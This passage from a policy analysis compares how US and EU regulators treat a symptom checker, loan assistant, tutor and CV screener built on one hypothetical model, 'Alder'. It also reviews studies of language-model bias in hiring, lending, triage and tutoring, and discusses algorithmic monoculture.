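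The loan assistant has no medical purpose, so medical device law doesn't apply to it. The bank can launch it without clearance from any US bank regulator, and the model risk guidance doesn't cover it. The bank may first face a firm legal test when it refuses an applicant, because it must then give accurate reasons and must not have discriminated. If an update to Alder changes the assistant's recommendations, the bank has to make sure that the reasons it gives are still the real ones.

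| Symptom checker | Loan assistant | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Needs authorisation before sale, unless the FDA chooses not to enforce | Needs no product authorisation | Different legal tests |
| The FDA has proposed tests for generative devices | Model risk guidance excludes generative AI | Gap |
| Device law gives patients no general right to reasons for each answer | The bank must give reasons for each refusal | Different legal tests |
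| A version for doctors may fall outside device law | A loan officer's approval doesn't remove the duty to give reasons | Different legal tests |
| If built like UpDoc, a fixed algorithm makes the treatment calculation | Alder itself recommends approval or refusal | Different facts |

These differences don't contradict each other. The FDA could correctly find that Alder gives safe advice about chest pain while a court correctly finds that a bank used it to give false reasons for refusing loans. The gap is also narrower than it may appear from the table, since the FDA's tests are only a proposal and a company seeking clearance today has no settled benchmark for a language model either.

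No row shows a different tolerance for risk. That would require comparing the error rates the two regulators accept for similarly serious harms, and neither the FDA's proposal nor the bank guidance sets such a rate for generative AI. The FDA has suggested a comparison with a median clinician, but the bank regulators have not suggested an equivalent for Alder, such as the error rate of a median loan officer.

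## What do education and employment regulators say about it?

Alder's tutor is subject to fewer binding rules than the other three products, while its CV screener may be subject to city, state and federal laws at once. Education authorities outside the EU have mostly published guidance, which a supplier can ignore without risking a fine. Discrimination law has applied to hiring for decades, and several American legislatures have added rules about hiring software. These rules concern products, or the decisions that schools and employers make with them, and none is a ruling on a named general-purpose model.

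### Schools in the EU

The AI Act treats four uses in education as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course
- evaluating what students have learned
- judging what level of education someone should receive
- watching for cheating during tests

These rules start in December 2027, the same day as those for hiring and credit. An amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

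Whether the tutor is high-risk depends mostly on whether its assessments count towards a grade. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, as high-risk, but not formative evaluation, which helps a student improve along the way. A tutor that corrects a pupil's fractions and then sets an easier exercise is therefore not high-risk. It becomes high-risk if it writes end-of-unit reports containing grades and teachers use them to decide pupils' marks. Alder's weights would be identical in both cases. If the supplier never intended the reports for marking, the school could become the provider, like the Copilot customer.

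The draft is less convincing about sorting pupils by ability. It classifies a tool that recommends a beginner or an advanced class as high-risk, but not one that adjusts the difficulty of the material. Its examples don't settle the case of a tutor that gives one pupil harder work and another easier work all year, which may sort them just as effectively as recommending a class.

The Act treats software that watches students during a live exam as high-risk, but not software that checks homework for plagiarism. It also exempts some otherwise high-risk systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished, as long as they don't profile people. The Commission applies this exemption to a tool that a human invigilator consults after noticing suspicious behaviour. That seems generous, since the tool's report could easily determine whether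 the student is investigated.

These details could still change. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Schools in England

England's Department for Education publishes product safety standards for generative AI in schools and colleges. It issued them as "expectations" in January 2025, then extended them and renamed them "standards" in January 2026. Suppliers should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, alert staff to worrying use, resist attempts to bypass the safeguards, and protect pupils' data and creative work. The 2026 version added material on children's thinking and feelings. For example, an AI tutor should prompt a pupil to try a problem before showing the full answer, avoid encouraging emotional dependence, and detect signs of distress so that staff can step in.

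The standards aren't law, and the department can't fine a supplier for not meeting them. They have some indirect force because schools must have regard to separate statutory guidance on keeping children safe, which covers filtering and monitoring and refers schools to the department's work on AI products. UK data protection law binds schools and suppliers regardless of the standards.

The standards apply to the product that pupils use. The department recognises that only companies further up the supply chain can meet some of them, but it holds the school's direct supplier responsible for checking. So the tutor's supplier would need assurances from Alder's developer, much as a medical device maker would under the FDA's proposal.

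### Schools in the United States

Federal law bars the US Department of Education from controlling the curriculum or choosing teaching materials, so it could not easily copy England's approach. Its main guidance on AI, a letter from July 2025, confirms that schools may spend federal grants on AI, including AI tutoring, if they follow existing law. The letter recommends that teachers lead the use of AI and that schools protect pupils' data, but it creates no new duties.

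The binding rules are older. Civil rights statutes prohibit schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, sex or disability, whether or not they use software. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) generally stops those schools from disclosing identifiable information in a pupil's records without a parent's consent. An exception lets a school share records with a supplier that does work the school's own staff would otherwise do. The school must keep direct control over how the supplier uses the records, and the supplier can't use them for other purposes. A tutor company that passed pupils' essays to Alder's developer for training would probably go beyond that exception. But families can't sue under FERPA, and the department's main sanction is to withdraw a school's federal funding, which would hurt the pupils too.

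The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services for children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information, and the Federal Trade Commission can seek fines from companies that break it. The Commission has long accepted a school's consent instead, if the company uses the data only for education. It tightened its rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The Commission considers that passing children's data to others to train AI isn't an integral part of a service, so companies need separate consent to do it.

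These privacy laws can determine what happens to a pupil's essay, but they don't cover whether the tutor explains fractions correctly. A school can buy the tutor without federal approval, and no federal rule sets an acceptable error rate for its answers.

### Education in the twenty-jurisdiction survey

Other countries have also left education largely to guidance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions with no developer at the technical frontier, so it leaves out the United States and China. Of its 101 instruments, which include laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, 25 govern a single sector. These 25 account for 97 of the 382 provisions recorded. Financial services have 21 of the 97 and health has eight. Education has none, and employment is not among the nine sectors with provisions.

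Education scored zero in the survey, although the researchers did find guidance on classroom use and on bias in assessment. That guidance fell below the survey's thresholds, which cover risks to a whole sector or society and serious incidents, such as deaths or grave violations of rights. A country could therefore have sensible rules on AI marking and still score zero. The survey also counts the AI Act as general AI law, even though the Act's high-risk list covers uses of AI in schools.

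Guidance may have less effect in education than in finance. All five instruments for finance are soft law, meaning they create no statutory duty, yet the researchers classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable. A financial regulator writes to firms it already supervises, and a firm that ignores the guidance can expect questions at its next review. An education ministry may have similar power over schools, but it usually has much less over the companies that sell them AI tutors.

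### Hiring and managing workers in the EU

The AI Act's employment list has two parts, recruitment and management. The first covers placing targeted job adverts, analysing or filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The second covers decisions on promotion, dismissal and the terms of work, allocating tasks based on a worker's behaviour or traits, and monitoring performance. Both include self-employed people, such as those who find work through a platform.

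Alder's CV screener clearly belongs on the list. Under the European Commission's draft, a system counts as evaluating candidates if it appreciably influences the hiring decision, for example by ranking applicants, even if it doesn't make the decision. If a recruiter lists the tasks and qualifications for a job and Alder only turns them into a job description, the Commission would exempt the tool from the high-risk rules as performing a narrow procedural task. But the tool is high-risk if Alder chooses the qualifications itself, because those choices affect who can get the job.

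According to Cuatrecasas, a system lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new high-risk duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This gives the software firm a reason to launch the screener early and then leave it unchanged. That would be difficult with a model like Alder, which its developer may update or retire. Replacing the underlying model looks like a significant design change, though a small update may not be.

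An employer can't easily check whether the screener disadvantages an ethnic group without data on ethnicity, and EU law restricts the use of such data. The July 2026 amendments to the Act let providers and deployers use it only when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias.

### City and state rules in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using covered automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers must also give candidates at least ten business days' notice and publish a summary of the audit results, though few have published audits.

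The audit compares selection rates. If the screener selects 250 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women, the rates are 25% and 15%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.6. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and can keep using the screener unless another law forbids it. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it could miss a screener that marks down older applicants. An update to Alder could also make the published ratio out of date.

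Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. The ban comes from House Bill 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act and which AI Law Tracker lists as in effect since 1 January 2026. Employers also may not use postcodes as a proxy for those groups, and they must tell workers and applicants when they use AI for such decisions. Under this law, a ratio of 0.6 could be evidence of a violation.

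California has two sets of rules. Its civil rights regulations on automated hiring tools, which took effect on 1 October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to these tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. Whether an employer tested the tool for bias, and what it did about the results, can matter in a discrimination case. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions will bind businesses from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but only for businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. A covered business must tell people about the tool beforehand and must usually let them opt out or appeal to a person who can change the decision. An exception covers tools that only assess ability for hiring or admission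 and work without unlawful discrimination.

Colorado's law has changed most. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it to June 2026, and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it starts on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) reports that it drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments. Companies must instead give notice before using a covered tool and explain any adverse outcome. Like California's privacy rules, the law covers lending, education, employment and health care together, so it could apply to several Alder products.

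Argento, Gordon and Wang, of the employment law firm Littler, add that Colorado employers must keep records for at least three years and offer a process for human review. The law divides liability between developers and employers according to fault, and it voids some contract clauses that would shift the cost from one to the other. Otherwise, Alder's developer might try to pass all of its legal risk to customers by contract. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so applicants can't sue under it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, until 2030 a company first gets 60 days to fix an alleged violation if a fix is possible.

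Companies still don't know exactly what Colorado will expect in January. The attorney general published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise doesn't bind future enforcement, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The Chamber is a business lobby with an obvious interest in delay, but it is right that a company can't design a review process around rules that aren't final.

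| Rule | Applies from | What it mainly requires of an employer |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice |
| California civil rights regulations | 1 October 2025 | No discrimination through automated tools; four years of records |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | No discriminatory effect; notice |
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Notice, access to information, and usually an opt-out or human appeal |
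| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation of adverse outcomes, correction of data, human review |

### Does a human reviewer change the verdict?

Employers often say that their software only advises and that a person makes the decision. Whether this helps them depends on the law.

In the EU, a recruiter's involvement doesn't affect whether the CV screener is on the high-risk list, because it doesn't change what the screener is for. In Colorado the law applies if the tool's output has more than a trivial influence on the decision. California's privacy rules are much narrower and apply only if the tool substantially replaces human judgement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that human review takes a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

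Suppose Alder ranks 200 applicants and the recruiter carefully reads the top ten CVs. For those ten, the employer has a good argument that a person decided and that California's privacy rules don't apply. The other 190 were rejected without anyone opening their CVs, so the screener seems to have made those decisions. Colorado's law would probably cover all 200. The employer could take more of its decisions outside California's rules by having recruiters properly review every application, but it would then lose most of the time the screener saves.

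### The federal position on disparate impact

A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it appears neutral but harms one group more than another. The US Supreme Court recognised the concept in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. An applicant doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. Once the applicant shows that a practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed and that the employer refused to adopt it.

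In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement as low a priority as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then moved to close its pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. Only Congress can repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but without the help of the agency's investigators.

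One such case involves hiring software from Workday. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used its tools. In May 2025 the judge let his age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates, and the case concerns a hiring product, not a general-purpose model. The case still matters to Alder's developer if the developer sells its own screener, because a vendor can be sued alongside its customers or instead of them.

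The impact ratio of 0.6 therefore has different consequences with each regulator. New York City requires the employer to publish it, Illinois may treat it as evidence of a violation, and the federal agency is unlikely to pursue it, although a private plaintiff may. These bodies agree on how often the screener selects women but differ over what the law requires and, at the federal level, over whether the government should spend its own resources enforcing it.

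### Inferring emotions

Suppose Alder can also estimate from a voice whether the speaker is angry, bored or upset. How EU law treats this ability depends heavily on who is speaking.

The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Some developers have copied the ban into their usage policies. In most other settings, emotion recognition is a high-risk use that companies may offer if they meet the Act's conditions.

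The European Commission's draft guidelines class software that detects anger in customers' voices as high-risk. If a call centre manager used the same software on the employees answering those customers' calls, the ban would apply, even if the model, microphone and error rate were the same.

The rules treat workplaces and schools differently because of the imbalance of power there, not because of accuracy. The Commission doubts the scientific basis of emotion recognition in general, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person isn't consistent. But a customer who dislikes the software can hang up, while an employee or a pupil often can't refuse, and a wrong reading could affect their pay or marks. So the difference in treatment isn't strictly a contradiction, because lawmakers considered power as well as accuracy.

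The medical exception is harder to justify on those grounds. A patient may depend on a clinician as much as an employee depends on a manager, and misreading a patient's mood could be dangerous. The best defence is that a medical use can benefit the person being assessed, and that medical device law separately requires evidence that the product works. The Commission also interprets the exception narrowly in its 2025 guidelines on banned practices, so an employer couldn't rely on it to monitor the whole workforce for stress or burnout.

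Software that detects a drowsy driver does not count as inferring an emotion, because fatigue is a physical state. Detecting a smile is also allowed, unless the system then infers that the person is happy. Relabelling the result as an attitude does not exempt the system, because the Commission treats an "angry attitude" as an emotion too.

The most important limit for a chatbot is that the rules cover only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The Commission interprets this as excluding inferences about a person's mood from the words they type. The EU ban would therefore not apply to an Alder tutor that noticed distress in a pupil's typed messages, which England's standards call for. If the tutor drew the same conclusion from the pupil's tone of voice, an EU school would need to show a medical or safety reason. Concern for a pupil at risk of self-harm might qualify, but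 checking whether pupils are bored would not.

The United States has no general federal ban on emotion inference. California's civil rights regulations state that hiring tools that analyse tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate, for instance against people with disabilities, but employers can still use tools that don't. In May 2026 the European Commission listed proposals to widen the EU's ban among the issues it is monitoring, but decided that changing the AI Act then would be premature, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

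### The four products side by side

The AI Act uses the same terms for all four products, but different authorities may supervise them. According to Cuatrecasas, the 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If Alder's developer sold all four products itself, the AI Office would normally supervise the tutor and the CV screener. It would not supervise the symptom checker, which is a regulated medical product, or the loan assistant if a bank subject to financial rules used it. If independent software firms built the tutor and the screener, national authorities would generally supervise those as well.

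The table lists the main verdicts on each product as of December 2026. The last column applies if the product also infers emotions from a user's face or voice.

| Product | United States | EU | EU, with emotion inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom checker | Allowed on conditions: needs FDA authorisation, unless the FDA chooses not to enforce | Allowed on conditions: medical device law now, high-risk duties from August 2028 if it needs an outside assessment | High-risk for patients at home; in a school or workplace, needs a medical or safety reason |
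| Loan assistant | Allowed on conditions: no product approval, but the bank must give true reasons for refusals and must not discriminate | Allowed on conditions: data protection law now, high-risk duties from December 2027 if it assesses individuals | High-risk when used on customers |
| Tutor | Allowed on conditions: no product approval, but privacy and civil rights laws apply | Outside the high-risk list if it only gives feedback; high-risk from December 2027 if its assessments count towards grades | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
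| CV screener | Allowed on conditions: discrimination law everywhere, plus audits, notices or appeals in some places | Allowed on conditions: data protection and equality law now, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

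## Does one model behave differently in a clinic, a bank, a school and a hiring office?

The different verdicts on Alder's four products could all be right if, in some uses, Alder makes more mistakes, treats people less fairly, or does more damage when it is wrong. Researchers usually look for unfair treatment with a counterfactual test. They give a model the same case twice, changing only one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name, and see whether the answer changes.

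Nearly all of the evidence comes from researchers giving written cases directly to models, though one study tested a finished product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. The results therefore mostly describe how a model behaves before a bank or employer adds its own data, filters and staff. These additions can make its behaviour better or worse.

### Tests of the same model in several sectors

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on shortlisting job applicants, approving consumer credit and escalating emergency patients. Each sector had 12 written profiles, each shown under 40 names that signal race and gender. The models rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference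 after correction for multiple comparisons.

On the five-point rating, Black-sounding names did slightly better than white-sounding names in hiring (by 0.047 points) and lending (0.045), with almost no gap in triage (0.003). The rankings are less conclusive. In hiring, the researchers could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 of a place. In lending and triage, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.13 and 0.23 places or more, respectively, so smaller gaps may exist.

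*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found a difference between sectors. The study collected 7,909 decisions from three Claude models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in hiring, lending and triage. Four of its 34 combinations of model, sector and prompt showed a consistent gap between groups, and all four were in hiring. In those four, applicants with white male names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the top group. In one combination, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of applicants with white male names and 65% of those with Black female names. The resulting impact ratio of 0.77 is below the 0.8 that US employment regulators have long used as a warning sign.

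But the researchers used 24 profiles in hiring and only 12 in each of the other sectors, and none of the four gaps was significant on the original 12 hiring profiles. Three of the gaps came from Claude Sonnet and Claude Fable, which they tested only in hiring. Llama is the only model found to have a gap in hiring and none in the other sectors, and even that difference could be due to the extra profiles.

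In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models score 32 versions of a loan application, a job application and a rental application, ten times each. Each version explicitly stated the applicant's race, gender, age, citizenship and education. All 18 models rated Black applicants higher than white applicants in hiring and housing, by averages of 1.1 and 1.6 points out of 100. In credit, 14 of the 18 did so. Claude Sonnet 5 was among the exceptions, so the direction of its bias changed with the use.

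Vohra and Ravikiran also tested Claude Sonnet 5, using names, and found no significant racial gap. The two results can both be true, because a model may react to the word "Black" but not to a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports the same problem more generally.

Models may also react to details other than race and gender. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for decisions in ten sectors. They changed a name or stated race, the prestige of a credential or source, or the wording of the same fact (a 95% survival rate became a 5% death rate). The table shows the share of decisions that changed in five of the sectors, and each figure is based on about 110 pairs of answers.

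| Decision | Name or race | Credential or source | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Treatment priority | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Loan approval | 0.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| College or school admission | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Investment recommendation | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |

Trivial edits, such as new punctuation or a synonym, changed about 5% of decisions, so the differences in the name column mean little. The 22.6% for investments is far higher, although some of those changes may be sensible. One case replaced a JP Morgan analyst with a retail investor's blog, and a careful human might also give the blog less weight.

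Basu and Chakraborty then had the models only extract facts from each case, while a fixed program applied a scoring rule to make the decision. The changes in hiring decisions fell to zero. In education, where the models had looked steadiest, wording now changed 16.3% of decisions and credentials changed 12.2%. A regulator asking which sector Alder is safest in would get opposite answers depending on the design tested.

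Even so, models do badly on hiring tasks in several of these tests. *FairLens* (2026) tested eight models that take images as well as text, and used another model to judge whether their answers were biased. For older people, the rate of biased answers was 21.5% in hiring, 15.2% in legal tasks and 8.8% in healthcare. This is reasonable evidence that some models' bias depends on the task, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the tasks weren't equally hard or open to bias.

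### Comparing GPT-4o across separate studies

None of these tests covers tutoring or grading schoolwork, so the only option there is to compare separate papers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appears in studies of clinics, hiring and tutoring.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared urgency ratings by AI models and nurses with those of physicians for about 1,500 children. GPT-4o matched the physicians in 76.1% of cases, compared with 53.1% for nurses and 47.0% for xAI's Grok 3. The gap between the two models was therefore larger than the gap between GPT-4o and the nurses.

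An accurate model can still treat patients unequally. In *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), researchers at Mount Sinai gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach with 500 cases and found no improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

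Results differ on other medical tasks. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models on written pain cases. None of 1,386 comparisons by race or sex was significant after correction, though the study couldn't rule out moderate differences in opioid decisions between groups. By contrast, human clinicians in one emergency department study gave opioids to 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores. The models did differ widely from one another in the treatment they chose. Depending on the model and its settings, the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

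In hiring, realistic detail exposed a bias that simpler tests had missed. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models on CVs. With a short prompt and an instruction to avoid bias, the models treated groups almost equally. When the researchers added a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

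In field experiments with paired CVs, employers have tended to favour white applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used the same method to test 14 models. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, much as the employers had, but the direction of bias shifted in later models. That shift doesn't mean newer models are simply fairer. Across 29 models and 177 occupations, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found an advantage for women and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled candidates, which New York City's bias audit could miss.

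Unfairness in tutoring may be less visible because a tutor rarely rejects anyone. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) gave models profiles of Indian and American students and measured how complex their explanations were. Income affected the explanations in every model tested. GPT-4o also varied its material with the prestige of the student's college, and the largest gap linked to disability was 0.38 standard deviations. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) swapped words such as "he" and "she" in student essays and found small to medium shifts in the feedback. Teachers may well do the same, so these results show unequal treatment, but not that a pupil would be better off with a human.

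For lending, the nearest evidence is on GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of GPT-4o. In 2024 Bowen and colleagues gave it 6,000 experimental mortgage applications, based on 1,000 real ones, and found racial disparities in its decisions. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four small open models on 8,373 applications that lenders had refused. They presented each application twice with the same income, debts and loan, once with figures for the applicant's own neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and once with figures for a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level.

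Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the matched versions, the largest gap in the study. Mistral 7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but it often gave more reasons for refusing the minority-neighbourhood version of the same application. Lenders have a duty to give accurate reasons, and an applicant who gets inaccurate ones may spend months fixing a problem that didn't cause the refusal. The researchers had stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage in the prompt. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably help, but a bank could remove that percentage.

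In 2023, human lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of white applicants for conventional home purchase loans. Those applicants had different finances, while Agarwal and colleagues compared identical applications, so we can't tell from the lenders' refusal rates whether the models are more biased than the lenders.

Sectors are hard to compare because results can depend on the test, even for the same model in the same sector. Morla and colleagues found no consistent gap in Llama 3.1 8B's loan decisions when they changed applicants' names, but Agarwal and colleagues found a gap of 20 points in the same model's loan decisions when they changed the neighbourhood. GPT-4o's triage scores, interview rates and tutoring complexity are also hard to compare because they aren't on a common scale. Ordinary noise can also be mistaken for bias. *Compared to What?* (2026) reran a well-known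 set of 70 decision scenarios and found that changing a person's demographic details moved the answers no more than a comparable paraphrase did.

### The same error rate with different consequences

Suppose that Alder had exactly the same error rate everywhere. Regulators could still be right to treat its uses differently, because the harm also depends on how many errors people catch and what the rest cost:

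Expected harm = answers × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × cost of an uncaught error

Take a tutor and a tool that suggests drug doses, both wrong in 2% of answers. The figures for detection and cost are invented.

| | Tutor | Dosing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors at 2% | 200 | 200 |
| Share that someone catches | 60% | 90% |
| Uncaught errors | 80 | 20 |
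| Average cost of an uncaught error | $5 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm | $400 | $400,000 |

Nurses and pharmacists catch most of the dosing tool's errors, yet it still does a thousand times as much harm as the tutor. To do as little harm as the tutor, it would need an error rate of 0.002%, or one wrong answer in 50,000. If the nurses came to trust the tool and caught only half of its errors, the harm would rise to $2 million with no change in the model.

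A CV screener is closer to the dosing tool than it might seem. An employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, and the applicant can't see how the screener treated other applicants. If nobody catches any of the 200 errors and each costs a qualified person $2,000 in lost earnings, the harm is again $400,000. Part of that is a transfer, since someone else gets the job, but the rejected person still loses the income. This supports strict rules for hiring even though a single mistake there is rarely dangerous.

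A single error rate is also too simple for a clinic, because an average across all cases would hide the errors that matter most. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, collected 960 responses from ChatGPT Health to 60 written cases. It was right in 93% of the clear cases that needed a doctor within weeks, but it recommended care that was too slow in 52% of the clear emergencies. Delaying emergency care can kill, while sending a healthy person to a doctor wastes time and money.

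The 52% figure calls for caution because it comes from only four cases, covering asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke. The test also made it answer with one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried different formats on other models. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

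Free text wasn't always better. On the four original emergency cases, the six models in the replication underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses in the original format and 50% of those in free text. Many free-text answers told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign appeared, which is hard to score as right or wrong. So a regulator can't take an error rate from a model's exam results and put it into the formula above. This supports the FDA's proposal to test the finished device.

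### When sectors share a fault

So far the evidence gives regulators good reasons to judge each use separately. The main counterargument is that Alder's products share the same weights, so a fault in those weights could affect all of them.

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized the concern in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how this can harm one person. An applicant who seems to have several chances can be rejected by every firm if they all use the same model.

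Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.032%, so we would expect fewer than one of the 1,000 to be rejected everywhere. If all five use the same screener with the same settings, they all reject the same 200 people. Both cases produce 1,000 wrongful rejections, and a regulator who audited each employer separately would find a 20% error rate in either case.

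The link is weaker across sectors because a bank and an employer ask Alder different questions about different documents. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) recounts that Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless extended the concern to general-purpose models in 2022, arguing that a shared base model carries its biases into every use built on it.

Chupilkin's study has the most direct evidence of this. Averaged over the 18 models, white men without degrees received the lowest scores of eight groups in credit, hiring and housing. They came last or second to last in 46 of 54 combinations of model and setting. Older applicants lost about 0.4 points in credit and hiring, but not in housing. These gaps are small, and the highest and lowest groups differ by only about three to four points out of 100. They wouldn't affect a strong applicant, but someone near the cut-off could lose both a loan and an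 interview to the same bias.

Some faults are shared across settings and don't depend on who is being ranked. Across the rankings for hiring, lending and triage, Vohra and Ravikiran found that the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place. That was at least as large as any demographic effect they estimated in those rankings, although the data couldn't establish which was bigger. A deployer could address the order effect by shuffling the list and asking the model again.

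Other faults appear in only one sector. The excessive mental health referrals have no obvious counterpart in a loan decision, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave Black applicants lower credit scores, but this pattern didn't extend to hiring or housing. A test in one sector can therefore warn the others of a possible fault, but each sector still needs its own tests.

Buying models from different developers would help only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially larger models and those from the same company. The hiring results in *Monocultural Biases* (2026) suggest that the benefit depends on the bias. Among ten base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants), some favoured Black applicants and others penalised them. But five of the ten gave significantly lower scores to people over 40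 and none gave them significantly higher ones, so older applicants would gain less from a market with many suppliers.

The theory has critics, including one of its originators. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk that one person is excluded everywhere. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement we would otherwise expect, since models may all fail on the same case because it is hard. The example's assumption that the five employers decide independently is also unrealistic, because human recruiters share prejudices and read the same CV. If Alder makes fewer errors than those recruiters, it might exclude fewer people.

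That defence depends on a comparison that sector regulators don't usually make. Each sees only the decisions in its own sector, so none would notice that the same person was refused both a loan and an interview. If the employment regulator found that Alder marks down people over 40, the bank's supervisor would have a good reason to check the loan assistant for the same fault, and the FDA could include age in its proposed subgroup tests. Correcting the fault once in Alder might help all four products if the training carries over from one context to another, but a bad update could reach them all just as quickly.

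## When does each response pay for the developer?

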